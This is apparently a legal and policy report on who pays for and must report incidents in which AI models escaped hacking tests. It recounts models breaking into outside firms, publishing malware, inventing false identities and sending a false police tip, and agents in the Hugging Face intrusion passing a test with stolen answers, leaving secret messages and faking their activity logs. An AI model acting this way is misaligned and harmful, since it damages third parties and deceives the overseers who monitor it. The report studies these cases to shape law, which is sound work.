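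Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, have suggested a way around the intent problem. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. They list five factors, including how far the system went beyond its instructions and whether it kept trying to get past obstacles. Mythos 5, which looked for cryptocurrency in order to open an email account, would score highly on both.

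Lee and colleagues stress that these factors aren't an established legal test. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity also makes the idea harder to use under the CFAA, because the court treated the assistant as a tool and looked for the person using it.

An older claim, trespass to chattels, covers deliberate interference with someone else's movable property, including computers. It is unlikely to succeed here, but unlike the CFAA, it does not require that someone knew they had no permission. A person who deliberately cuts down a tree is liable even if they believed it was their own. The booking company could argue that the lab likewise meant its model to break into a machine and was mistaken only about whose it was. The lab would answer that it never meant the model to touch any machine outside the test. In California the company would also have to show that the intrusion impaired its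 system, and the deleted accounts might be enough to prove that.

### Product liability in the US and the EU

Product liability can spare a claimant from proving carelessness. Under US law, a business that sells a defective product can be liable for the injury or property damage it causes, even to someone who never bought it. The booking company would have to show that the model was a product, that it was defective and that the lab had put it on the market.

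Product liability claims over AI models have become easier to argue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims based on the chatbot's design go ahead. Lee and colleagues note that the court did not decide whether those claims were right. Character.AI had also offered its chatbot to the public, whereas a lab that lets an evaluator test an unreleased model hasn't sold it to anyone. And product liability traditionally covers injury and property damage, so an outside firm may be unable to recover purely financial losses.

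The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill, would help with some of this. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue developers over defective design. The bill text published by the committee refers to harm to a "business or consumer", so a company could at least bring a claim.

In the EU, companies can't claim under the Product Liability Directive because only natural persons can. The new version treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault, but it applies only to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is too late for any of the incidents. It covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not a stranger reading it, and it excludes property that people use only for work. A customer of the booking company might therefore have a claim under these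 rules if the model destroyed their personal files. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and a lab would certainly argue this about an internal model.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the recent incidents have revived the argument over who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, is among those discussing another attempt at such a law.

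Until then, a European firm has to rely on national law, which varies considerably. French law has no general rule against compensating purely financial loss, so a French booking company might recover its $180,000 by proving carelessness. German law starts from a list of protected interests, such as health and property, and makes recovery harder for a firm that has lost only money.

### How would a lab and an evaluator split the bill?

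A business that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. If an electrician rewires a house badly and starts a fire next door, the neighbour normally sues the electrician, not the homeowner. A lab could similarly argue that it hired a specialist to build a closed network and that the specialist should be liable for leaving it open.

The client is still liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor. American courts may also make an exception and hold the client liable when the work is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions. Anthropic has warned that such tests are safe only with proper containment, which comes close to describing that kind of work. In England the same warning might help Anthropic, because the Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that the exception covers only work that is exceptionally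 dangerous whatever precautions anyone takes. Even in the US, the exception may not cover a hacked database, because courts developed it for physical harm.

The contractor rule probably protects a lab less than it would protect an ordinary client, such as a homeowner who hires an electrician, because the lab supplied something dangerous and operated it. The lab chose the model, removed its safeguards and ran it on its own servers. The booking company can sue over those decisions without holding the lab responsible for the evaluator's actions. In the January incident, the quit command failed because of an error in Anthropic's own testing software, which had nothing to do with Irregular. The evaluator can't use the lab's role as a defense either, because the evaluator built the network.

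If a court finds both companies careless, it also has to decide how much the claimant can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full award from either company. The company that pays can then demand the other's share through a contribution claim. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses. Some other states make each defendant pay only its own share, so the claimant can't collect the full award if one defendant has no money.

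Dividing fault fairly requires a good record of who did what. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, discusses AI agents from different companies that pass work to each other, often without a log that a court could use. An evaluator's test has fewer participants but a similar problem, because the lab has the model's transcripts and the evaluator has the network records. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility unless it can show otherwise. A similar presumption against the lab would help an outside firm a lot. The lab would pay first and then argue with the evaluator, whose contract and logs it can obtain much more easily than the firm can.

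The contract between the lab and the evaluator may change who ultimately pays. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one can recover from the other. Neither normally limits what the outside firm can claim, because that firm never signed the contract.

Suppose the booking company wins its negligence claim and the jury puts 50% of the fault on the evaluator, 40% on the lab and 10% on the company for using a weak password. The company's share of the fault reduces its award from $180,000 to $162,000. The table shows the result if the company collects as much as it can from the lab, which then recovers what it can from the evaluator.

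| Rule and contract | Booking company receives | Lab finally pays | Evaluator finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, no relevant clause | $162,000 | $72,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint liability, evaluator indemnifies lab in full | $162,000 | $0 | $162,000 |
| Joint liability, evaluator's debt to lab capped at $50,000 | $162,000 | $112,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint liability, evaluator has no money | $162,000 | $162,000 | $0 |
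| Each pays only its own share, evaluator has no money | $72,000 | $72,000 | $0 |

The contract makes no difference to the booking company as long as the lab can pay the whole award, but it matters a great deal to the evaluator. Although Irregular could afford a claim of this size, fully indemnifying the lab against a large intrusion might ruin such a small company. The indemnity would also give the lab less financial reason to do its own check of the network.

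If the booking company has cyber insurance, its insurer may pay most of the $180,000 and then take over the claim against the lab and the evaluator. This might be the most realistic way for such a case to reach court, because an insurer can afford to sue and may have several similar claims.

The contracts between Irregular and the labs are not public, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which is what a company might say if it expected Irregular to pay. Anthropic was more generous and said it would fix matters as if it alone were responsible. If Anthropic keeps to that, an outside firm doesn't have to work out which of the two companies was at fault. But a public statement isn't a contract with the firm, and it doesn't stop Anthropic from recovering money from Irregular afterwards.

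### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it bars the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law would cover both companies in the booking company's case, because the lab developed the model and the evaluator at least arguably used it.

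Few courts would probably have accepted the argument even without AB 316. Lee and colleagues mention a Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. Under AB 316, a claimant does not have to litigate the point.

Lee and colleagues describe the law as narrow, since defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others share the fault. It doesn't create strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. A lab can't argue that it owes nothing because Mythos 5 decided on its own to publish malware, but it can still argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected a model to do that. This allows much of the excluded argument to return as a dispute about foreseeability. To rebut it, the booking company would need evidence of what the lab already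 knew about its models.

AB 316 also leaves open how to divide responsibility between several companies. Srinivasan makes this criticism about chains of AI agents, and it applies equally to a lab and an evaluator. Each can argue in court that the other was careless without blaming the AI.

### Should labs pay even when they were careful?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks negligence is the wrong standard for the most capable AI systems. Like Jack Nelson of Ivanti, he compares them to dangerous wild animals. The owners of such animals chose to keep them and have to pay for any harm they cause, even if the cage was well built. Labs likewise choose to build systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict or control.

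A negligence claim depends on whether the lab skipped a precaution that a reasonable lab would have taken. If nobody in the industry knows how to contain a model reliably, a lab could take every standard precaution, cause serious harm and owe nothing. Under strict liability, the lab would pay for the harm anyway, which gives it a reason to invent better precautions or to drop a test whose likely damage outweighs its value. Courts are badly placed to judge whether a test is worth running, because they rarely ask whether a company should have been carrying out a risky activity at all.

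Weil also warns that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, while current law holds nobody responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That is a fair description of the hacking statutes, but it is too strong for negligence, which could cover the booking company's loss if a court accepts that the model damaged the company's property.

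Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sort AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether someone can be held to account for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). They borrow from medieval English law, which treated owned dogs differently from foxes and wolves. In their scheme, a dangerous system with an owner is a pit bull and needs closer regulation. A dangerous system without human oversight or an identifiable owner is a wolf, and under existing law it may be hard to make anyone pay for the harm it causes.

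Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario. The pit bull scenario fits better, at least for compensation, because OpenAI is now known to have owned the agents. The owners of the models in Irregular's tests are also known. Victims can therefore identify the companies, but they still have to prove fault and a recoverable loss.

Some legislators have proposed strict liability. A Rhode Island Senate bill from 2025 would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable to people who weren't using the model, for conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a human had done it. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October 2026 that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft, called the CLAIM Act, would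 make it easier for third parties to sue. The booking company is one such third party, and under a law like this it wouldn't need to find out what the lab's engineers had checked.

Removing the need to prove carelessness doesn't automatically make purely financial losses recoverable, though. The traditional rules on tigers and explosives also mainly cover injury and property damage. A strict liability law would have to explicitly cover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Otherwise, the booking company could recover nothing even without having to prove carelessness.

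A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would instead require fault for liability. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) sets out the terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the CFAA to make operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss, and developers liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

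In the booking company's case, the developer test would be much easier to meet. A lab that orders a hacking test knows that its model may be able to hack, so the dispute would be only about whether its safeguards were reasonable. An evaluator that counted only as an operator could avoid liability by showing that it didn't know the network was open. The bill would therefore direct claims at the lab even when the evaluator had made the worse mistake. That might be acceptable if the lab can recover the money through its contract, but lawmakers should at least decide whether they want this result.

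Not everyone wants new legislation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party and with the White House. The Trump administration prefers to rely on lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. In October, a White House group on advanced AI told companies to report incidents and fix any harm. But a firm in the booking company's position might lose its lawsuit, which matters a great deal if lawsuits are supposed to replace regulation.

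Maarten Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly resembles other products and that tort law needs specific refinements rather than an overhaul. He points out that courts already handle uncertain causation in medical cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with different treatment. One difference he sees is that AI may produce benefits its developer can't charge for.

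That difference supports the main objection to strict liability here, that it would discourage testing. A hacking test helps everyone who might later face the model, but under strict liability the lab and perhaps the evaluator would pay for every accident. A lab might respond by testing less, by leaving the safeguards on and learning little, or by avoiding the realistic scenarios that are most useful. Small evaluators might leave the business because they couldn't get insurance.

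The objection is weaker if the same rule applies after release. A lab that skipped a test would have to pay for any harm the untested model did to the public, which could cost far more than a test accident. So imposing strict liability only on testing would be a mistake. The worry about small evaluators is harder to dismiss. The simplest answer is to place strict liability on the lab and leave the evaluator liable for its own negligence, since the lab earns most of the money from the model and can build the cost of accidents into its testing budget.

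### Who has sued so far?

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue OpenAI, Independent Tribune reported. He also told CBS that he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme for defenders, and as a host of AI models it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the labs.

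Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, which he attributed to "structural reasons". LASST's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

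LASST relies on California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST also uses AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents in its defence. This may not be enough, because a claimant still has to prove every part of its own case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI will presumably say that it didn't know its agents were inside Hugging Face until days later. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

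Because LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, it also has to show that it was itself injured. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. That may satisfy a court, because the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. But those hours are an odd substitute for the cost of cleaning dozens of hacked servers, and the suit doesn't ask for damages. It asks for an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, whether directly or through agents.

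California's suit, filed on 16 November, wouldn't compensate Hugging Face either. Besides the court order and the surrender of profits, the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, before the intrusion, asked a court in late September to block the development of models without independent oversight. None of the plaintiffs in these cases is asking for money to cover an outside firm's repairs, but any of the cases might produce a ruling that helps such a firm, particularly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

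More claimants could come forward. According to Stanciuc, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees might sue too, and they could also sue their employer, which would then face claims on top of its repair bill.

The firms hit through Irregular's network are still anonymous, and any of them could settle with a lab without the public finding out. A private settlement would suit the booking company because each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, and a contested case with technical experts could easily cost more than $180,000. But if every firm settled privately, no court would rule on how a lab and an evaluator should share the cost.

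## Did US law require anyone to report the incidents?

US law probably didn't require anyone to report the incidents. In summer 2026, only California had a law in force requiring labs to report AI safety incidents, and it mostly covered incidents that kill or injure people. The Hugging Face intrusion arguably fits one part of that law's definition. The incidents in Irregular's tests almost certainly don't, and Irregular had no duty to report anything. Data-breach laws put duties on the hacked firms, not the labs. Consumer-protection laws let state officials investigate, but only after they learn of an incident some other way.

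### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the beginning of 2027. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
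2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

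SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks among the possible sources of catastrophic risk, so the obstacle under the second kind is the amount of damage required. The booking company in the earlier example lost $180,000, and a model would have to do more than 5,000 times as much damage to reach the threshold.

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The shorter deadline won't apply to events outside the definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

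### Did OpenAI's agents deceive OpenAI?

The Hugging Face intrusion did not kill or injure anyone, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena break that kind into three conditions, all of which must be met.

One condition for reporting is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had done this. The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, but they may just have been using every means available, and nothing public showed that they had hidden what they were doing. Falsifying records is a clear way to subvert monitoring, and there is now evidence that agents did so. Mission Local reported that an August investigation by METR found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI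 Incident Reporting* adds that some of them succeeded in falsifying their transcripts.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. KQED took it to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because ExploitGym was meant to measure whether models could exploit software flaws.

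The last condition, that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubt that an intrusion with limited financial loss and no injuries meets it. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the harm an agent could do, so the condition must require more than that. METR's findings also strengthen the case that it was met, since hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack and falsify their records are more alarming than one that finds a flaw in a sandbox. But a lab could still decide in good faith that the incident was far from causing 50 deaths.

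It's also unclear whether SB 53 covered the internal model behind most of the intrusion. The law covers only frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and LawAI notes that public data doesn't show whether this model passed that threshold. If it didn't, SB 53 wouldn't have required anyone to report its conduct, however deceptive it was.

California's officials have taken a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but Snow spoke about two weeks before METR described the faked logs. Nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer without a detailed account of what happened, which is what the report is supposed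 to provide. Arnold and Llerena had already criticised the law for this kind of circularity.

### Why the Irregular incidents are a weaker case

The fourth kind fits Irregular's tests much less well, because the models don't seem to have deceived the labs. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI had wrongly told their models that they were offline. Irregular's network was open, so the models also had no working barrier to subvert.

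Claude Mythos 5 did mislead other people when it published malware as an ordinary software package. The definition does not cover this, because it includes only deception "against the frontier developer". For the same reason, it would not cover the false identities that Mythos 5 invented during UK AISI's test.

One counterargument comes from Anthropic's September experiments, in which Mythos 5's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated misled a monitor, much as a faked log might have. But Anthropic ran that monitor after the event, and it attributed the model's claim to biased reasoning, not an attempt to fool anyone. A regulator who accepted the argument would still have to explain how breaking into a poorly protected small firm demonstrated a catastrophic risk.

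Google's case is weaker again. Gemini guessed some credentials and stopped, on Google's account, and nothing suggests that it hid this from Google.

### What an evaluator has to report

These laws place the duty to report on companies that train frontier models. Irregular only tests them, so it had no duty to report to California and will have none in New York or Illinois when their laws take effect. It could have reported voluntarily, because SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires OES to provide a channel for "a frontier developer or a member of the public". The outside firms could also have used that channel if they had known about the break-ins.

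Leaving evaluators out of the reporting requirement matters because a lab's 15-day deadline starts when the lab discovers the incident. OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of their incidents from Irregular. If Irregular had said nothing, the deadline would never have started, even under a law with a much lower reporting threshold.

Some evaluators do publish their own failures. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluator Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts in November, although no regulator had required it. Neely thinks both stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. That pressure exists only when the target knows about the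 attack, and the firms hit through Irregular's network did not know.

Even if a report had been mandatory, SB 53 would not have required OES or the lab to tell those firms that a model had attacked them. A report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), OES will share them with the governor and legislators, and companies can have trade secrets removed first. From 2027, OES will also publish an annual summary.

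### Breach notices and federal rules

Every US state has a data-breach notification law. California's requires a business to tell residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information that the business holds, normally within 30 days of discovering the breach. The duty falls on the business that held the data, so a firm that learned from a lab that a model had broken in could have to notify its own customers, while the lab would not. KQED contrasts this duty with the lack of a similar requirement for AI companies to tell the public what their models have done.

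Many of the intrusions wouldn't trigger these laws anyway. California's definition covers a name combined with sensitive data such as a social security number or medical information, or an email address combined with the password that opens an account. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded email addresses and read private chats, which probably isn't enough on its own. The credentials it took might be enough, depending on whose they were. Hugging Face's AI policy manager, Ian Reynolds, said the agents there read no "datasets, models or other user records". OpenAI's account of agents copying private evaluation data is hard to reconcile with his statement, but evaluation data isn't personal information.

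Federal cyber-incident rules also place the reporting duty on the organisation that was attacked. Listed companies, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, but this rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. That requirement takes effect only after CISA issues a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so. Even then, the duty falls only on the organisation under attack, and only if it works in a covered sector such as energy or health care.

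There has also been a voluntary federal scheme since October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents, then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The next day, three agencies published recommended practices for incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and compromises the measures its operator set up to limit it, whether or not anyone outside is harmed.

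That definition clearly fits the Hugging Face incident. It is less certain that it fits Irregular's tests, where the main limit on the models didn't exist. A company that didn't want to report an incident could argue that its model had compromised nothing, and under a voluntary scheme it could decline to report without giving a reason.

### Consumer protection as a way to ask questions

State attorneys general can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and several have used this power against OpenAI. Its main advantage is that they can demand documents without waiting for a critical safety incident.

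Lawyers disagree about how far consumer-protection law reaches. Vivian Dong of LASST, the group that later sued OpenAI, told MLex (2026) that a state might bring a false-advertising case if a lab's safety practices didn't match its public claims. Such a case could cite OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated". Alan Raul, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum and lectures at Harvard Law School, called it a "stretch" to apply consumer law to an internal test that didn't directly affect consumers. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks these laws are most flexible when an attorney general uses them. He pointed to a clause in Alabama's law that covers any other "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" practice in business.

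Raul is probably right about many of the eventual lawsuits, but a state can learn a lot from an investigation that never leads to one. The greater weakness is that a state can't investigate until it has a reason to ask. Alabama sent its subpoena about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. No attorney general could have asked Google about Gemini in June, because nobody outside the company had reason to. Wilf-Townsend himself said that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident, and that specific new laws are still needed even though the old ones are flexible.

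### What California might change

In August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face incident and most of the Irregular incidents, but it might miss an attack that mainly disrupts a service, such as the flood of packages at RubyGems.

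Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to California's AI laws by 16 November. One change was to redefine critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large labs had recently reported. Newsom also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models. This had been part of SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

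"Loss of control" could be a hard test to apply to the Irregular cases. Opus 4.7 was roughly following its prompt, on a network that was open by mistake, and labs might disagree about whether that was a loss of control or a setup error.

LawAI's proposed amendments avoid much of this problem by listing events that a company can observe. A lab would have to report whenever a model circumvented its controls or carried out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm followed. It would also have to report unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model and disruption of critical infrastructure. OES could add categories by regulation.

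LawAI would also base the duty on the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including unreleased ones and those below the 10^26 threshold. It would also have to report near misses and anything else it considered important for public safety, public health or national security, and keep the evidence for five years. OES could compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts and publish its findings.

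The table applies the existing law and the newer proposals to three situations.

| Rule or proposal | Hugging Face intrusion | Opus 4.7's break-in from Irregular's network | Model tries to leave a sandbox but fails | Must the evaluator report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Doubtful | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | Covered | Unclear | Probably, as a near miss | No duty on anyone |
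| LawAI's proposal | Yes | Yes, as a cyberattack | Yes, as a near miss | No |

None of the proposals would require an evaluator to report an incident. LawAI's would let OES warn other developers about a shared weakness, but neither it nor OpenAI's would give the outside firm a right to be told about a break-in to its systems. It would be fairly simple to require the evaluator to tell the lab within a few days and the lab to tell the firm.

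The limits on METR's inquiry at OpenAI strengthen the case for giving the state power to investigate, because an official with subpoena power wouldn't have to accept them. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

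### Could a broader duty backfire?

Near misses are the most likely to generate too many reports, since a large lab's hacking tests might produce thousands of failed attempts to get past a barrier. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise less urgent events in periodic reports. In an emergency, a lab could send a brief notice and write the full account later. That seems workable, and it suits SB 53's purpose, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes as producing evidence for future policy. Completed break-ins are much rarer, so there is little reason to hold them for a quarterly summary.

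The risk of discouraging voluntary searches like Anthropic's is more serious. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A lab that expects a subpoena whenever it finds an incident may search less.

LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Such a duty may matter more than the reporting deadline. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic didn't notice until late September. A 72-hour limit that started on discovery would not have shortened that delay.

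GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, also proposes piloting safe harbours as an incentive for companies to report early and candidly. Reducing a regulator's penalty in return for a prompt and honest report seems reasonable. But if a safe harbour also blocked the outside firm's claim for compensation, that firm would have to bear its own losses to encourage the lab to report.

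### Where the law stood in early December

California's recommendations, published on 18 November, propose expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In early December, SB 53's definition had not changed, and Newsom was planning another executive order so that agencies could start preparing for the bills before they pass (KQED, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*).

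New York and Illinois were about to start enforcing the same definition. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028, which might uncover incidents that its reporting rules miss. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, calls for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them.

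Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required a company to report a breakout. Members of Congress were preparing bills on reporting, and a group of House Democrats had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their incident logs. Six large AI companies, including the four labs in Irregular's tests, had signed a White House accord promising controls and audits. But another Irregular customer that found an old intrusion in its transcripts at that time could still have decided for itself whether to tell anyone in the United States.

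## Does the EU AI Act reach a model that is still being tested?

The EU AI Act almost certainly applies once a lab has released a model in the EU, even if the lab keeps testing it. The European Commission thinks the Act also covers testing before release. Some lawyers disagree, and a model that a lab never releases may fall outside the Act altogether. The Act's reporting duty is broader than California's, but its definition of a serious incident is poorly suited to a hacked database. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their intrusions but had not opened a formal investigation of either.

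### A law about products

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is essentially a set of trained weights. A system is a working set-up built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added a section on models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The section on models relies on some definitions from the older section on systems, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the Act to hacking tests.

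The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies its rules for models to "providers". A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it commercially available in the EU for the first time. A lab that does this counts as a provider even if it is in California.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act could cover an internal model that California's law does not. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

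The Act is hard to apply to hacking tests. It requires labs to run adversarial tests, but labs often run them before they have a product. When an American lab lets Irregular test an unreleased model, the lab hasn't supplied that model to anyone in Europe.

The EU AI Act may cover some models that a lab only uses internally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as placed on the market if a lab uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that maintains a lab's public chatbot might qualify, but a model in a hacking test probably wouldn't, unless the Commission decided that safety testing was essential to the lab's products.

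### The exclusion for testing, and its exception

Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The work must still comply with other EU law. The article ends with an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release. The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the amended *Article 2* keeps the testing exclusion unchanged. OpenAI disclosed the first intrusion almost two weeks later, so the unchanged text doesn't show that legislators were content with the exclusion after the intrusions.

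The Act defines real-world testing narrowly, so its exception for such testing may not cover Irregular's tests, even though the models reached real companies. The term means temporarily trying out an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A typical case might be a hospital that tries diagnostic software on real patients before the maker sells it.

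The labs and Irregular were instead measuring hacking ability in what they believed was a closed simulation. The Act also defines a written plan for real-world testing and participants' informed consent, but nobody can write a plan or obtain consent in advance for an accident.

The definition depends on what the testers were trying to do, and an open network doesn't change that. A lawyer could still argue that the exception should cover models as well as systems, because the exclusion does, and that only where the model acted matters. That argument is weak but not hopeless. UK AISI's test comes a little closer to meeting the definition because the institute deliberately switched on internet access, but the intended targets were still simulated networks.

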